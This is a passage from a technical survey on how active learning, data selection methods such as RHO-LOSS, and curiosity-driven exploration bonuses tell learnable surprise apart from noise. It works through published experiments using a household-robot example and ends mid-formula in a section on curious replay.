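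To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded the probability it assigned to each correct answer during training. In the standard dataset, with about 400,000 training questions, 25–30% of the examples started with a low probability and stayed there. They call these collective outliers, meaning groups of examples that resemble each other but differ from everything else. Some of these questions required reading text in the image, and others required outside knowledge, such as what a car's bonnet emblem stands for. A second dataset had ambiguous questions, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

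The active learning methods selected these examples first. Uncertainty-based methods ranked them highly because the model's confidence in them never rose. Diversity-based methods also selected them because they were unlike the examples already labelled, and kept selecting them because the model never learned to represent them properly. Random sampling selected them only in proportion to their share of the dataset.

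When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly collective outliers, active learning became two to three times as sample-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This explains why active learning failed, but removing outliers isn't a practical fix, because finding them required labels for the entire pool, which active learning is meant to avoid.

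Some of the outliers were also outliers only for the models tested. For example, a question about the word on a wall is easy for a network that can read text, but a network without that ability has no hope of answering it. Other questions can't be reliably answered by any network, such as one about an object on a shelf that doesn't specify which object.

Random labels cause the same failure. Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, made a toy dataset of four crescents of points, one for each class, and gave the points in one crescent random labels. Least-confidence sampling chose almost all its examples from that crescent and ended with 53.67% accuracy. Their own method, designed to avoid noise, reached 84.68%.

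Khosla and colleagues then tested images, using pools that were 80% noise. In one test, they added repeated pictures from a single class, with random labels, to photographs of house numbers. After ten rounds, accuracy was 54% with random choice and 30% with least confidence. Anyone able to add such pictures to a pool could therefore control which examples the learner chooses to have labelled. But when the noise consisted of plain squares in 100 colours, least confidence beat random choice by about 5 points on the house numbers and 7 on a dataset of ordinary objects. The paper's conclusion that uncertainty scores do worse than random choice on noisy data is too broad, given these results.

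In theory, expected information gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the entropy that comes from noise. Both teams tested an approximation called BALD, which looks for examples on which slightly different versions of the same network disagree. It didn't beat random choice on visual questions. On the house numbers, it beat random choice 85% to 80% when the noise was plain black images, but lost 43% to 54% when the noise looked like real digits. The subtraction is correct, but a neural network's estimate of how much it would learn from an example can be badly wrong.

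*Sample Noise Impact on Active Learning* (Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) simulated a learner that had an exact measure of how much of its uncertainty was permanent, using a classifier trained on every available label as a stand-in for the best achievable one. Least confidence measures how far the current model is from 100% certainty. The paper's score measures how far it is from the well-trained classifier's certainty. If a handwritten digit is so ambiguous that even the well-trained classifier is only 60% certain of it, and the current model is 55% certain, the least-confidence score is 45 points and the paper's score is 5.

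On most of the six real tasks, the informed score did best or tied for first. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, its accuracy averaged 50.8% over the run, compared with 48.5% for random choice and 46.2% for plain least confidence. It did much worse on an artificial problem made of 200 small clusters, half of them with random labels. There, the informed score cut the share of noisy examples it selected from 39% to 10%, but its accuracy averaged 24.5%, compared with 38.6% for random choice, because it undersampled most of the clusters. A learner can therefore pick examples that are each worth learning and still end up with a poor training set.

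### Subtracting the surprise that would remain

Nobody has the well-trained classifier in advance, since having it would make further training pointless. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), by Mindermann and colleagues, replaces it with a practical substitute. Their method, RHO-LOSS (short for reducible holdout loss), is for cases where the data is already labeled but there isn't enough time to train on all of it.

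Before the main training starts, they set some data aside and train a small reference model on it. They use this model once to compute the loss on every example in the main training set. Then, at each training step, they draw a large random batch of candidates, compute the current model's loss on each one, and train only on the candidates with the highest scores, where

score = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

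Suppose the household robot applies this to the records in its buffer. Its held-out records come from a mixture of homes, a few of which have glass doors. In bits, the scores might be:

| Record | Current model | Reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar wooden door opens as usual | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The robot hits a glass door | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| A loose wire reports a bump in an empty hall | 10 | 10 | 0 |
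| A fair die lands on four | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |
| A stiff cupboard, well known to the robot but not to the reference model, opens | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |

If the robot ranked these by loss alone, the loose wire and the glass door would tie. The reference model separates them because it could partly predict the collision with the door but not the false bump from the wire. A score can also be negative, as in the last row.

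The formula follows from a direct definition of value, in which the best example is the one that most reduces the loss on the held-out data once the model has learned it. Testing that for every candidate would mean training a new model for each. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. Write e for the example and H for the held-out data, and take everything the model has already learned as given. Then

log p(H | e) − log p(H) = log p(e | H) − log p(e)

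because both sides equal the logarithm of p(H, e) / [p(H) · p(e)]. The left side is how much the example helps to predict the held-out data. The right side is how much the held-out data help to predict the example, which is the difference between two losses on that example. One reference model can therefore score every candidate. Strictly, it should have learned both the held-out data and everything the main model has seen so far, but that would require constant retraining, so Mindermann and colleagues train it on the held-out data alone.

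This score is close to the measure of value we wanted, provided the held-out records resemble the situations the agent will face. If those records came only from flats with wooden doors, the reference model would also assign the collision with the glass door about 10 bits of surprise, so the collision would score about zero.

Selecting examples takes extra computing time, though. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which re-examines methods for training language models efficiently, lists three sources: training the reference model, running it over the training set, and running the main model on all the candidates at every step. The first two can be done once and reused for many training runs, but the third must be repeated in each run. Suppose a learner scores 320 candidates and trains on 32. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces a prediction, so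 training on 32 examples takes about as much as 96 forward passes. Scoring the candidates adds another 320, for a total of 416 per step. The chosen examples must therefore teach the model more than four times as much as random ones to match the efficiency of random sampling.

Mindermann and colleagues had in mind a setting where extra machines score the examples, which saves time but not electricity. Whether the scoring is worthwhile depends on which resource is scarce. Somebody training on a large part of the internet will never run out of random examples, so selection has to save at least as much computing as it uses. Extra computing is easier to justify for a robot that has to hit a door to get one more record, because it helps the robot learn more from the records it has. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the same subtraction to agents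 that learn by trial and error.

### Hard examples and rare ones

*Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) explains that outliers score low under RHO-LOSS because both models have a high loss on them. According to *No Train No Gain*, Mindermann and colleagues considered outliers unwanted because they are less likely to appear at test time. That is true of any single outlier but may not be true of outliers as a group.

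Suppose a tenth of all doorways belong to 1,000 rare kinds, such as saloon doors and bead curtains, and each kind accounts for one doorway in 10,000. In 10,000 records, the robot will on average see about 368 of these kinds exactly once, and those kinds will make up about 3.7% of the doorways it meets in future. It has only one record of each, which resembles no other, so it can only memorise the case rather than learn a pattern. If a selection rule discards records that resemble no others, the robot could get all of that 3.7% wrong.

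RHO-LOSS would discard most of them. A held-out set of 1,000 records has only about a 10% chance of containing any given rare kind. If the kind is missing, the reference model predicts the bead curtain as badly as the main model does, so the bead curtain scores about zero, just like the loose wire. A larger held-out set would help, but it would leave fewer records for the main training. The robot can't tell the two apart by inspecting the record either, which is why Wang and colleagues ignored lone observations.

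Noise also determines whether it is safe to keep only a dataset's hardest examples. Suppose the robot has 1,000 records of gaps that it tried to pass through, and it fits through every gap wider than some threshold. If the records are accurate, it can keep only the two hardest, which are the widest gap it could not pass through and the narrowest gap it could. Those two locate the threshold as well as all 1,000 do.

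Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 results are wrong. Most of these errors will lie far from the threshold, where a wrong result is extremely surprising, so they will have the highest losses in the dataset. If the robot keeps only the 20 records with the highest losses, about half will be errors, compared with 1% of the original set.

Deleting easy records also requires a model accurate enough to identify them. If the robot had tried only three gaps, its ranking of the other records would mostly reflect which three it happened to try. Karamcheti and colleagues found a hint of this on the standard dataset, where their active learners did relatively better when they started with half of the pool labelled than with a tenth, though they still didn't beat random choice. Hard examples are a good choice once a learner has plenty of accurate data, but they are risky if it is just starting or can't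 trust its labels.

### Data from a different source

So far the extra examples have come from the source on which the model will have to perform. If they come from elsewhere, they can help in small amounts and do harm in large ones. For example, suppose the robot wants to know how far it rolls after braking in its new flat. Single measurements scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and it has made ten of them. It also has measurements from another flat with smoother floors, where it rolls 4 centimetres further. If it adds m of these and averages everything, the expected squared error is

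100 / (10 + m) + [4m / (10 + m)]²

The first term is the scatter, which shrinks as measurements accumulate. The second is the bias towards the wrong flat, which grows.

| Measurements from the other flat | Squared error, all measurements equal (cm²) | Squared error with the best weighting (cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 6.3 |

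Adding five foreign measurements improves the estimate, but adding 20 makes it worse than using none. If the robot had 100 measurements from the new flat instead of ten, adding even ten foreign ones would make the estimate slightly worse.

This is almost undetectable from surprisal. To a model that predicts the new flat perfectly, a measurement from the other flat is on average only about 0.12 bits more surprising than one from the new flat. No filter could identify such measurements one at a time, yet 100 of them raise the error by 41%.

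In the last column, the robot gives the foreign measurements as a group the best possible weight, so adding more of them always helps. The damage comes from treating them as equal to the local ones. But to find the best weight, the robot would need to know the 4-centimetre difference, which it could only estimate roughly from its own ten measurements.

### Choosing by structure or by results

Two papers from 2026 try to set such weights automatically. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) assume that the model's future tasks are unknown. They therefore look for data with high epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, hoping that this structure will help on many tasks.

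Their selection method, EpiSelect, chooses among whole sources of text, such as scientific papers or computer code. During training it repeatedly fits a curve to the loss on each source and extrapolates it to find the level at which the loss should stop falling. In the simplest case, where text from one source teaches nothing about the others, their formula for the value of more text from a source reduces to

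value = α × (current loss − predicted final loss)

where α describes how steeply the loss falls as text accumulates. This is much the same subtraction as in RHO-LOSS, with a forecast in place of the reference model. Suppose two sources both have a loss of 3.0. If one should level off at 2.9 with an α of 0.5, its value is 0.05. If the other should level off at 1.8 with an α of 0.3, its value is 0.36. EpiSelect would then draw about 42% of the next batch from the first source and 58% from the second, although both are equally surprising now.

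Su and colleagues trained language models on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 30 sources and tested them on ten tasks. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% accuracy with EpiSelect, 42.8% with the best existing selection method tested, and 42.2% with no selection. For models with 124 million parameters, the averages were 39.5%, 39.4% and 38.7%. These gains are small and come from three runs each. Their evidence that epiplexity predicts performance on new tasks includes a correlation of 0.88, based on only five sources of text.

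This collection replaced an older benchmark that had proved useless for comparing selection methods. On the older benchmark, a model trained only on the largest source, ordinary web pages, outperformed one trained on data chosen by the best existing selection method.

In a second experiment, Su and colleagues had one copy of GPT-2, a small language model, write training text for another copy. They rewarded the writer according to how much each batch improved the learner's predictions on all the text written so far. When they based the reward on the current batch alone, the writer could get a higher reward for text to which the learner assigned a very low probability, and its output drifted towards noise. They measured this drift by perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as hard to predict. The original GPT-2 had a perplexity of 25 on real text, 58 on the output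 when the reward covered all the text so far, and 170 when it covered only the current batch. When they rewarded predictable text instead, almost half of the four-token sequences in the output were repeats.

The full method kept the text closer to real language, but the learner got worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its perplexity rising from 24.7 to 27.4. Text from a writer with no reward raised it less, to 26.6. Every learner improved on a set of language-understanding tasks, but the differences between the writers were small compared with the variation between runs.

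Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, judge examples by how they affect the model's loss, without considering how surprising they are. They train reward models, which estimate how much people will like a language model's answer, on pairs of answers in which somebody preferred one. They first give every pair a weight of 1, train the model, and measure its loss on a small, carefully chosen target set. They then calculate how giving each pair slightly more weight would have changed that loss. They raise the weights of pairs that would have lowered the loss, reduce the weights of those that would have raised it, and train again.

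One test used about 155,000 preferences from ordinary users to train a model for questions on science, mathematics and coding. With equal weights, the loss on unseen target questions was 0.6631, barely better than the 0.6931 expected from chance. With learned weights, it was 0.5572. The training data contained much more relevant information than a model could extract by treating every pair equally. When the team mixed in data from suspected bots, the method reduced the weights of those pairs and restored the lost performance in almost all cases.

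Driss and colleagues learned the weights with a model of half a billion parameters, then reused them to improve models of up to 7 billion. They also trained a simple rule that predicts an example's weight from its text, to weight examples that arrived later.

All of this depends on having a target set. The one in the science test contained 6,796 pairs, but a much smaller set was also useful. For every total number of science pairs the team tried, reserving 250 to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all of them. The team didn't test world models. If the result carries over to them, a robot in a new home could start by collecting 250 records there and use them to decide how much weight to give each of its 50,000 old records.

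## How do exploration methods separate learnable surprise from noise?

A learner that selects examples from a dataset can waste time on noisy ones, but an agent that acts can also collect more of them. If a flickering screen keeps the household robot in the hall, most of its replay buffer will soon be images of flicker, and it will have little else to learn from.

Designers steer an agent's choices with an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching situations expected to teach the agent something. At each step the agent receives

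total reward = task reward + β × bonus

where β sets how much the bonus counts. By trial and error, the agent learns to act in ways that bring a high total. Bonuses are most useful when task rewards are rare. A robot that is rewarded only for reaching a charger several rooms away may wander for days without reaching it once, and until it does, the task reward gives it no guidance.

### Rewarding prediction error

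The simplest bonus is the world model's own error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, had agents predict features of the next observation, meaning a short list of numbers into which a neural network condenses the image. The bonus is

bonus = ‖predicted features − observed features‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of the difference. At each step the agent predicts, acts, looks, and scores its own mistake. As the model learns a place, the error there falls and the agent has reason to move on.

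This works surprisingly well. The team trained agents on the bonus alone, without access to the score, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. With one choice of features, the agents outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, hitting bricks leaves patterns that are harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. It also avoids losing its last life, because that resets the wall to an arrangement it can already predict. The researchers suspect the agents do well partly because designers lay out games so that new sights lead towards success.

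Burda and colleagues then built an environment in which the bonus should fail. They started with a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the agent begins in the room farthest from the goal and gets a task reward only at the goal. No agent found the goal without a bonus, but agents with the prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough.

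This is the noisy-TV problem, and Burda and colleagues point out that it doesn't require true randomness. An agent can get stuck in the same way if its model is too simple or its camera sees too little of the room.

Noise can trap a curious agent even when nobody has added a source of it, such as a television, to the environment. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found a trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which a getaway car robs banks in a set of mazes. Each time the car leaves a maze and returns, the banks move to random places. A curious agent learned to drive in and out continually while dropping dynamite that exploded at times it couldn't predict. Its score was a misleading measure of its exploration, because the score rose when banks happened to reappear on top of the car, even as the agent covered less and less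 of the maze.

One partial remedy is to use features that leave out irrelevant noise. A network can learn such features by being trained to predict, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. If a TV screen flickers regardless of what the agent does, the flicker doesn't help predict the action, so the network need not represent it. But the method fails if the agent controls the screen with a remote, because the flicker then depends on its actions.

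### Rewarding unfamiliar observations

Random network distillation avoids predicting the future altogether. It uses a network with random weights that never change, which converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network trains to reproduce those numbers, and the bonus is its error:

bonus = ‖fixed network's output − second network's output‖²

The numbers are meaningless, but they depend only on the observation, so predicting them involves no chance. The second network predicts them well for observations like those it has trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones. A coin toss can't keep the robot occupied for long under this bonus, because heads and tails both soon become familiar.

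Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario and Space Invaders an action that replaced the next frame with tiled photographs. Random network distillation was among the best methods without this action, but the photographs trapped agents that used it. The researchers concluded that the method remains vulnerable whenever a trap contains many new images.

Counting visits is an older way to measure familiarity. The usual bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, so it falls from 1 to 0.1 over 100 visits. The bonus for a room falls at the same rate whether or not the robot could learn to predict that room. Counting also requires the robot to recognise places it has been before, which is difficult if it identifies them by images that never repeat.

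### Rewarding disagreement between models

Plan2Explore trains several networks on the same experience. They start from different random weights, so they make different predictions about situations they have not yet learned. The bonus is the spread of those predictions:

bonus = average of ‖one network's prediction − mean prediction‖²

Unlike prediction error, disagreement can be calculated without observing the outcome, so the agent can simulate possible routes, calculate the bonus at each step and choose a promising route before it moves.

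Disagreement should also fade on pure noise. Networks trained on squared error learn to predict the average outcome, which is grey for a screen of random black and white pixels. If each network moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards every observation, the gap between any two networks' predictions shrinks by a tenth each time, whatever appears on the screen. After 50 observations, only about 0.5% of the original gap remains, although every network still predicts every picture incorrectly.

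Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested this in three grid worlds where agents had to open doors and move objects. They added a distraction that produced random observations when the agent took certain actions. Success rates fell to almost zero for methods based on prediction error, random network distillation and the variety of states visited. Plan2Explore and the team's new method, both of which use ensembles, kept solving the tasks.

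The researchers call such methods immune to noise by construction, but in their own results, a simulated four-legged robot using Plan2Explore covered noticeably less of a maze when they added noise. Hou and colleagues found a larger effect in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. Their ensemble method visited 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed without noise, and 61% when one of its actions could replace the observation with random numbers. One likely reason is that the networks also use the random observation as input for their next prediction. Each random observation is new to them, so they may keep disagreeing about what comes next.

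The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction, because different starting weights don't guarantee different predictions about something none of them has seen. If they were all trained only on data from three flats without glass doors, they may all predict that the first glass door is an open passage. Their disagreement will then be close to zero, so the bonus will not send the robot to investigate the door.

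### Rewarding information gain

Other methods try to reward Bayesian surprise itself. VIME, a method from 2016, represents the agent's beliefs as a probability distribution over the parameters of its world model. After each observation it updates that distribution, and the bonus is

bonus = KL(beliefs after the observation ‖ beliefs before it)

Latent Bayesian surprise applies the same idea to beliefs about a hidden summary of each transition rather than about all the network's parameters. On a random screen, both bonuses should fall to zero once the agent has learned that the screen is random. According to Hou and colleagues, methods that maintain such beliefs take a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

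Joseph and colleagues use an ensemble as a cheap substitute for a full set of beliefs. Their method, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), also corrects a flaw in Plan2Explore, which scores each step of an imagined trip separately. If the networks disagree about one corridor junction, Plan2Explore can give full credit for imagining the same junction 15 times. CIG uses

bonus = log(disagreement + noise − redundancy)

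The noise term is the ensemble's typical error on its training data. Redundancy is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the trip would have resolved.

Suppose disagreement at the junction is 4 and the noise term is 1. The first visit has a bonus of log 5, or 1.61. If the next step is about exactly the same question, the redundancy is 4²/5 = 3.2 and the bonus falls to log 1.8, or 0.59. If it is about an unrelated question on which the networks disagree as much, the bonus is 1.61 again. A step on which they agree completely has a bonus of log 1, or 0.

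The ensemble is only a crude approximation of beliefs, though. With five networks, exploration amounts to finding out which of five hypotheses is right. That provides at most 2.3 bits of information, so a single observation could use up the whole bonus. Joseph and colleagues simplified the calculation so that later steps can still receive a bonus, but the result is no longer formally guaranteed to bound the information gain. When they removed the simplification, the four-legged robot stopped exploring its maze early in training.

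CIG had the best average score of seven methods across 12 tasks. In one grid world with many rooms, it achieved about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore. But in another grid world, a method that seeks varied states solved about twice as many instances as CIG when there was no noise. In a small environment that most methods covered quickly, Plan2Explore and random network distillation finished sooner than CIG. Removing the redundancy correction made the four-legged robot explore more slowly, but also removing the noise term made no clear difference. So most of CIG's resistance to noise probably comes from the ensemble, which Plan2Explore has too.

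### Rewarding improvement

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two bonuses in 1991 that Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, treat as the starting points of this field. One was raw prediction error. The other was learning progress, the fall in prediction error as the agent trains:

bonus = error before an update − error after it

Rewarding progress should give no reward for noise, because a model can't get better at predicting it. But this version measures the errors before and after learning on the same observation. If a learner moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards whatever it sees, its error shrinks to 0.9 of what it was and its squared error to 0.81, so measured progress is 19% of the original squared error. This is equally true of a random picture, because the learner has become better at predicting the picture it just saw, even though that picture will never recur. In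 this simplest case, rewarding progress is the same as rewarding squared prediction error, scaled down by a constant.

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures progress on a new observation instead. The agent keeps a queue of recent observations, actions and prediction errors. A second network, the error model, uses the queue to learn how large an error the previous version of the world model would make in a given situation. When the agent acts, it calculates

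bonus = previous version's expected log error − current version's log error

The previous and current versions of the model predict a random screen equally badly, so the bonus averages zero. Hou and colleagues prove, assuming noise of constant size, that the bonus is at least proportional to the information gained. A zero bonus therefore means the model has learned nothing, but a large bonus doesn't guarantee that it has learned much. Because the bonus uses a logarithm, reducing an error from 0.04 to 0.01 gives the same bonus as reducing one from 4 to 1, so an agent could spend a long time improving predictions that were already good enough.

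In the team's tests, noise reduced the method's performance least. It visited 77% of the Mountain Car combinations without noise and 67% with it, while the ensemble visited more without noise but dropped further when noise was added. In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, the method covered 1,434 on average when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards reaching places far from those already visited covered slightly more, so another bonus may work better for an agent in an environment with little noise.

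Progress is also slow to measure, because the method gives no bonus until the queue is full and the models update only at intervals. If the robot has never opened a door, it has no record of progress for what lies behind that door, and the error model can only extrapolate from similar places.

### Subtracting the noise

If the robot knew how much of its error was noise, it could subtract that part and explore the rest. In 2021 Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to do this with a network that makes two predictions, one for each pixel's next value and one for its variance. Averaged over the pixels,

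bonus = squared error − η × predicted variance

where η sets how much to subtract. The network trains on a loss that divides each squared error by the predicted variance and adds the logarithm of that variance. It can therefore reduce the penalty for an error by admitting uncertainty, but admitting too much is also costly.

If the two parts of the loss have equal weight, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the current average squared error. That is correct for a random screen, but the calculation is the same for a room that the robot has not learned yet. If the variance prediction adapts faster than the picture prediction, the bonus disappears and the robot leaves a room it could have learned. The researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees the subtraction removes only noise, and that the variance may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which a curious robot is supposed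 to visit.

In grid worlds with four and six rooms, a noisy TV hardly affected an agent rewarded for prediction error minus estimated noise, while an agent rewarded for raw error visited far fewer states. In Super Mario and Space Invaders, the team set η, the weight on the noise estimate, to 2, so a random screen whose noise was estimated well carried a penalty. Their agent did best when random photographs were added as noise, but did worse than random network distillation without them. When Hou and colleagues tested the same method on Mountain Car, it visited only 33% of the combinations of position and velocity without noise and 13% with it. These results are hard to reconcile, partly because each team was comparing its own method with rivals it had less reason to tune.

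Bhaskara and Wang arrive at a similar subtraction by asking what a curious agent should maximise. Their answer is the improvement in the world model's predictions on everything the agent has visited so far, because training on a new place can spoil what the model knew about old ones. Checking every past observation after every step would take far too long, but most of the terms cancel. Consider something the robot saw at step 100. Its contribution is the error at step 100 minus the error at step 101, plus the error at step 101 minus the error at step 102, and so on to the end of training. Only the first and last errors remain. Improvement over the whole run is therefore the sum, over all visits, of

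error at the time of the visit − error at the end of training

provided that early and late improvements count equally.

The agent can't measure its final error in advance, so Curiosity-Critic trains a small network, called the critic, to estimate it. At each step, the world model makes a prediction and trains on the outcome. The critic then trains on the error that remains, and the bonus is the original error minus the critic's estimate. This resembles the subtraction in RHO-LOSS, with the critic in place of a reference model trained on held-out data. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how unpredictable a place is.

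Bhaskara and Wang argue that the critic corrects itself, but this works only when it underestimates the noise. If it underestimates the noise at the random screen, the bonus stays high, so the robot keeps returning and the critic gets more data. If it overestimates the noise in a learnable room, the bonus is near zero and doesn't lead the robot back to collect the data that would correct the mistake.

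### One room to learn and one screen to ignore

A small example compares these bonuses. The robot can look at a room it has mastered, an unlearned room that always shows the same picture, or a screen that picks black (0) or white (1) at random for every pixel on every visit. For the unlearned room and the screen, the model first predicts 0.5 for every pixel, then moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each observation. The ensemble has two members, whose predictions start at 0.3 and 0.7. For information gain, the robot starts with equal probabilities that each pixel is random or fixed, and that a fixed pixel is black or white.

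"Early" means the first visit, or the second for progress on new pictures, since measuring progress requires two visits to compare. "Late" means the fiftieth visit. All figures are averages per pixel except those for random network distillation, which are based on the assumptions that an unfamiliar picture gives an error of 1 and that learning one random picture doesn't help with the next.

| Bonus | Mastered room, early and late | Learnable room, early | Learnable room, late | Random screen, early | Random screen, late |
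|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Random network distillation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0.5 bits | 0 |
| Progress on the same picture | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Progress on new pictures | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error minus final error, if known | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

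Late in training, the screen gets the highest score from prediction error, random network distillation and progress on the same picture. These are the bonuses that would keep the robot watching the screen.

Ensemble disagreement and information gain rank the learnable room and the screen equally at first, because nobody could tell them apart on a first visit. The robot has to look at the screen a few times to discover that it is random. The method in the last row avoids even those looks, but only by assuming that the robot already knows which errors will remain. Curiosity-Critic and the variance method both have to estimate this, and their estimates are also uninformed at first.

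### Half a grid of noise

Bhaskara and Wang built a larger version of this problem to test Curiosity-Critic. Their world is a 30 by 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half has a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels. Neighbouring cells have shifted copies of each other's pictures, so learning one can help with the next. In the right half, every visit to a cell produces 200 new random pixels.

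The agent starts on the noisy side, next to the border, and moves one cell at a time. It makes 30% of its moves at random and otherwise goes to the neighbouring cell with the highest average bonus so far. The world model predicts each cell's picture from its row and column, and takes one training step per move. After 35,000 moves, the researchers measured the distance between predicted and actual pictures, averaged over the 450 learnable cells. A model that predicted grey everywhere would score 7.07. They ran each method five times.

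| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on learnable cells (± standard deviation) | Share of last 5,000 moves in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | about 0% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32.2% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on pictures | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1.3% |
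| Random network distillation on positions | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate average for each cell | 1.91 ± 0.07 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the world. Random network distillation did almost as badly when it computed novelty from the pictures, but the same formula beat random movement when it used position instead. The designer's choice of observation can therefore matter more than the choice of bonus.

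One-step progress, measured on the same picture, did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this mainly to the variability of single measurements. If the critic perfectly predicted the average error after an update, its bonus would equal one-step progress on average, so its advantage must come from averaging out random variation and pooling experience. The version that kept a separate running average for each cell reduced the error to 1.91. The neural network's final error was slightly lower, though the difference was within the variation between runs. Its error fell much faster, dropping below 3 after 13,400 moves, compared with 25,300 for the separate averages, 21,700 for random network distillation on positions, and 34,400 for one-step progress.

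The researchers say that the agent that sought rarely visited cells wasted too many visits on noise. That doesn't seem to explain why its error was more than twice the random agent's, since it spent more of its late training in the learnable half. The critic with separate averages reached 1.91 with only 32% of its late moves in that half, so something besides the share of time spent there must matter. The model trained only on the picture in front of it and had no replay buffer, so the order of visits may have affected how much it forgot.

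The test also favored the critic, because whether a cell was noisy depended only on its column, which the critic received as an input. After 400 moves, its average estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true value. In a home, a straight line wouldn't separate the noisy areas from the learnable ones. Random movement had an advantage too, since the grid had no walls and the agent started beside the learnable half. The researchers didn't test ensemble or information-gain methods because those need more than one world model, so the results don't show whether a critic would beat Plan2Explore or CIG.

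### Images that are new, learnable and useless

Some surprises are learnable but not worth learning, and filtering out noise doesn't remove them. Suppose the screen in the hall shows an endless series of nature films instead of static. The robot can learn how antelopes run and how waves break. Its predictions improve, the models in its ensemble disagree about each new film, and its beliefs keep changing. Every bonus in the table could therefore keep the robot in the hall, even if the bonus is measured accurately.

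*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) separates information from its value, which it defines as the extra reward an agent can expect if it acts on that information as well as possible. By this standard, searching an empty part of a maze is valuable because it narrows the search, while watching television has no value unless it can help the agent get more reward. To calculate this value, however, the agent would have to know how to act optimally.

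As a practical alternative, they suggest testing the world model on a fixed set of transitions and giving a bonus only when its accuracy exceeds its previous best. Accuracy has an upper limit, so the total bonus does too, and the agent can't keep earning it by watching the television. Another term would guide the agent towards unfamiliar places, but it would cancel out over time, so the agent couldn't accumulate reward by staying in one place.

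Lidayan and colleagues gave only a small numerical demonstration of this form of curiosity, but they used Mountain Car to test the principle of rewarding new records. The car has to reach a flag at the top of a hill, which ends the attempt. When they rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. When they rewarded increases in the greatest distance reached so far, with some smoothing, it learned to reach the flag sooner than it did without a bonus.

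Whether this works for curiosity depends on what is in the fixed set. If the set consists of doorways, stairs and furniture, watching films about antelopes will hardly improve the robot's accuracy on it. But the robot has no transitions from rooms it hasn't entered, so somebody has to supply them or let the robot refresh the set as it explores. Lidayan and colleagues suggest refreshing it regularly so that learning doesn't stagnate. But if the robot draws the new set from its own replay buffer after a week in front of the screen, the set will be full of footage of antelopes, and watching more films will earn a bonus again.

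## Does seeking and replaying surprises produce a better world model?

Most exploration experiments measure how much of its surroundings an agent visits. A more direct test is to train the same world model on different data and compare how well it predicts, or how well an agent can plan with it. In experiments that did this, choosing data by prediction error often worked better than choosing it at random, but other methods worked as well as prediction error or better.

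### Replaying what the model predicts badly

Many agents draw their training batches uniformly at random from the replay buffer, which is a problem when the environment changes. Suppose the household robot has stored 500,000 records when its owner brings home a dog. After the robot stores another 10,000, on average only about 2% of the records in each batch will date from after the dog's arrival.

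Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, give each record a priority and draw records in proportion to it:

priority = c · β^v + (|loss| + ε)^α

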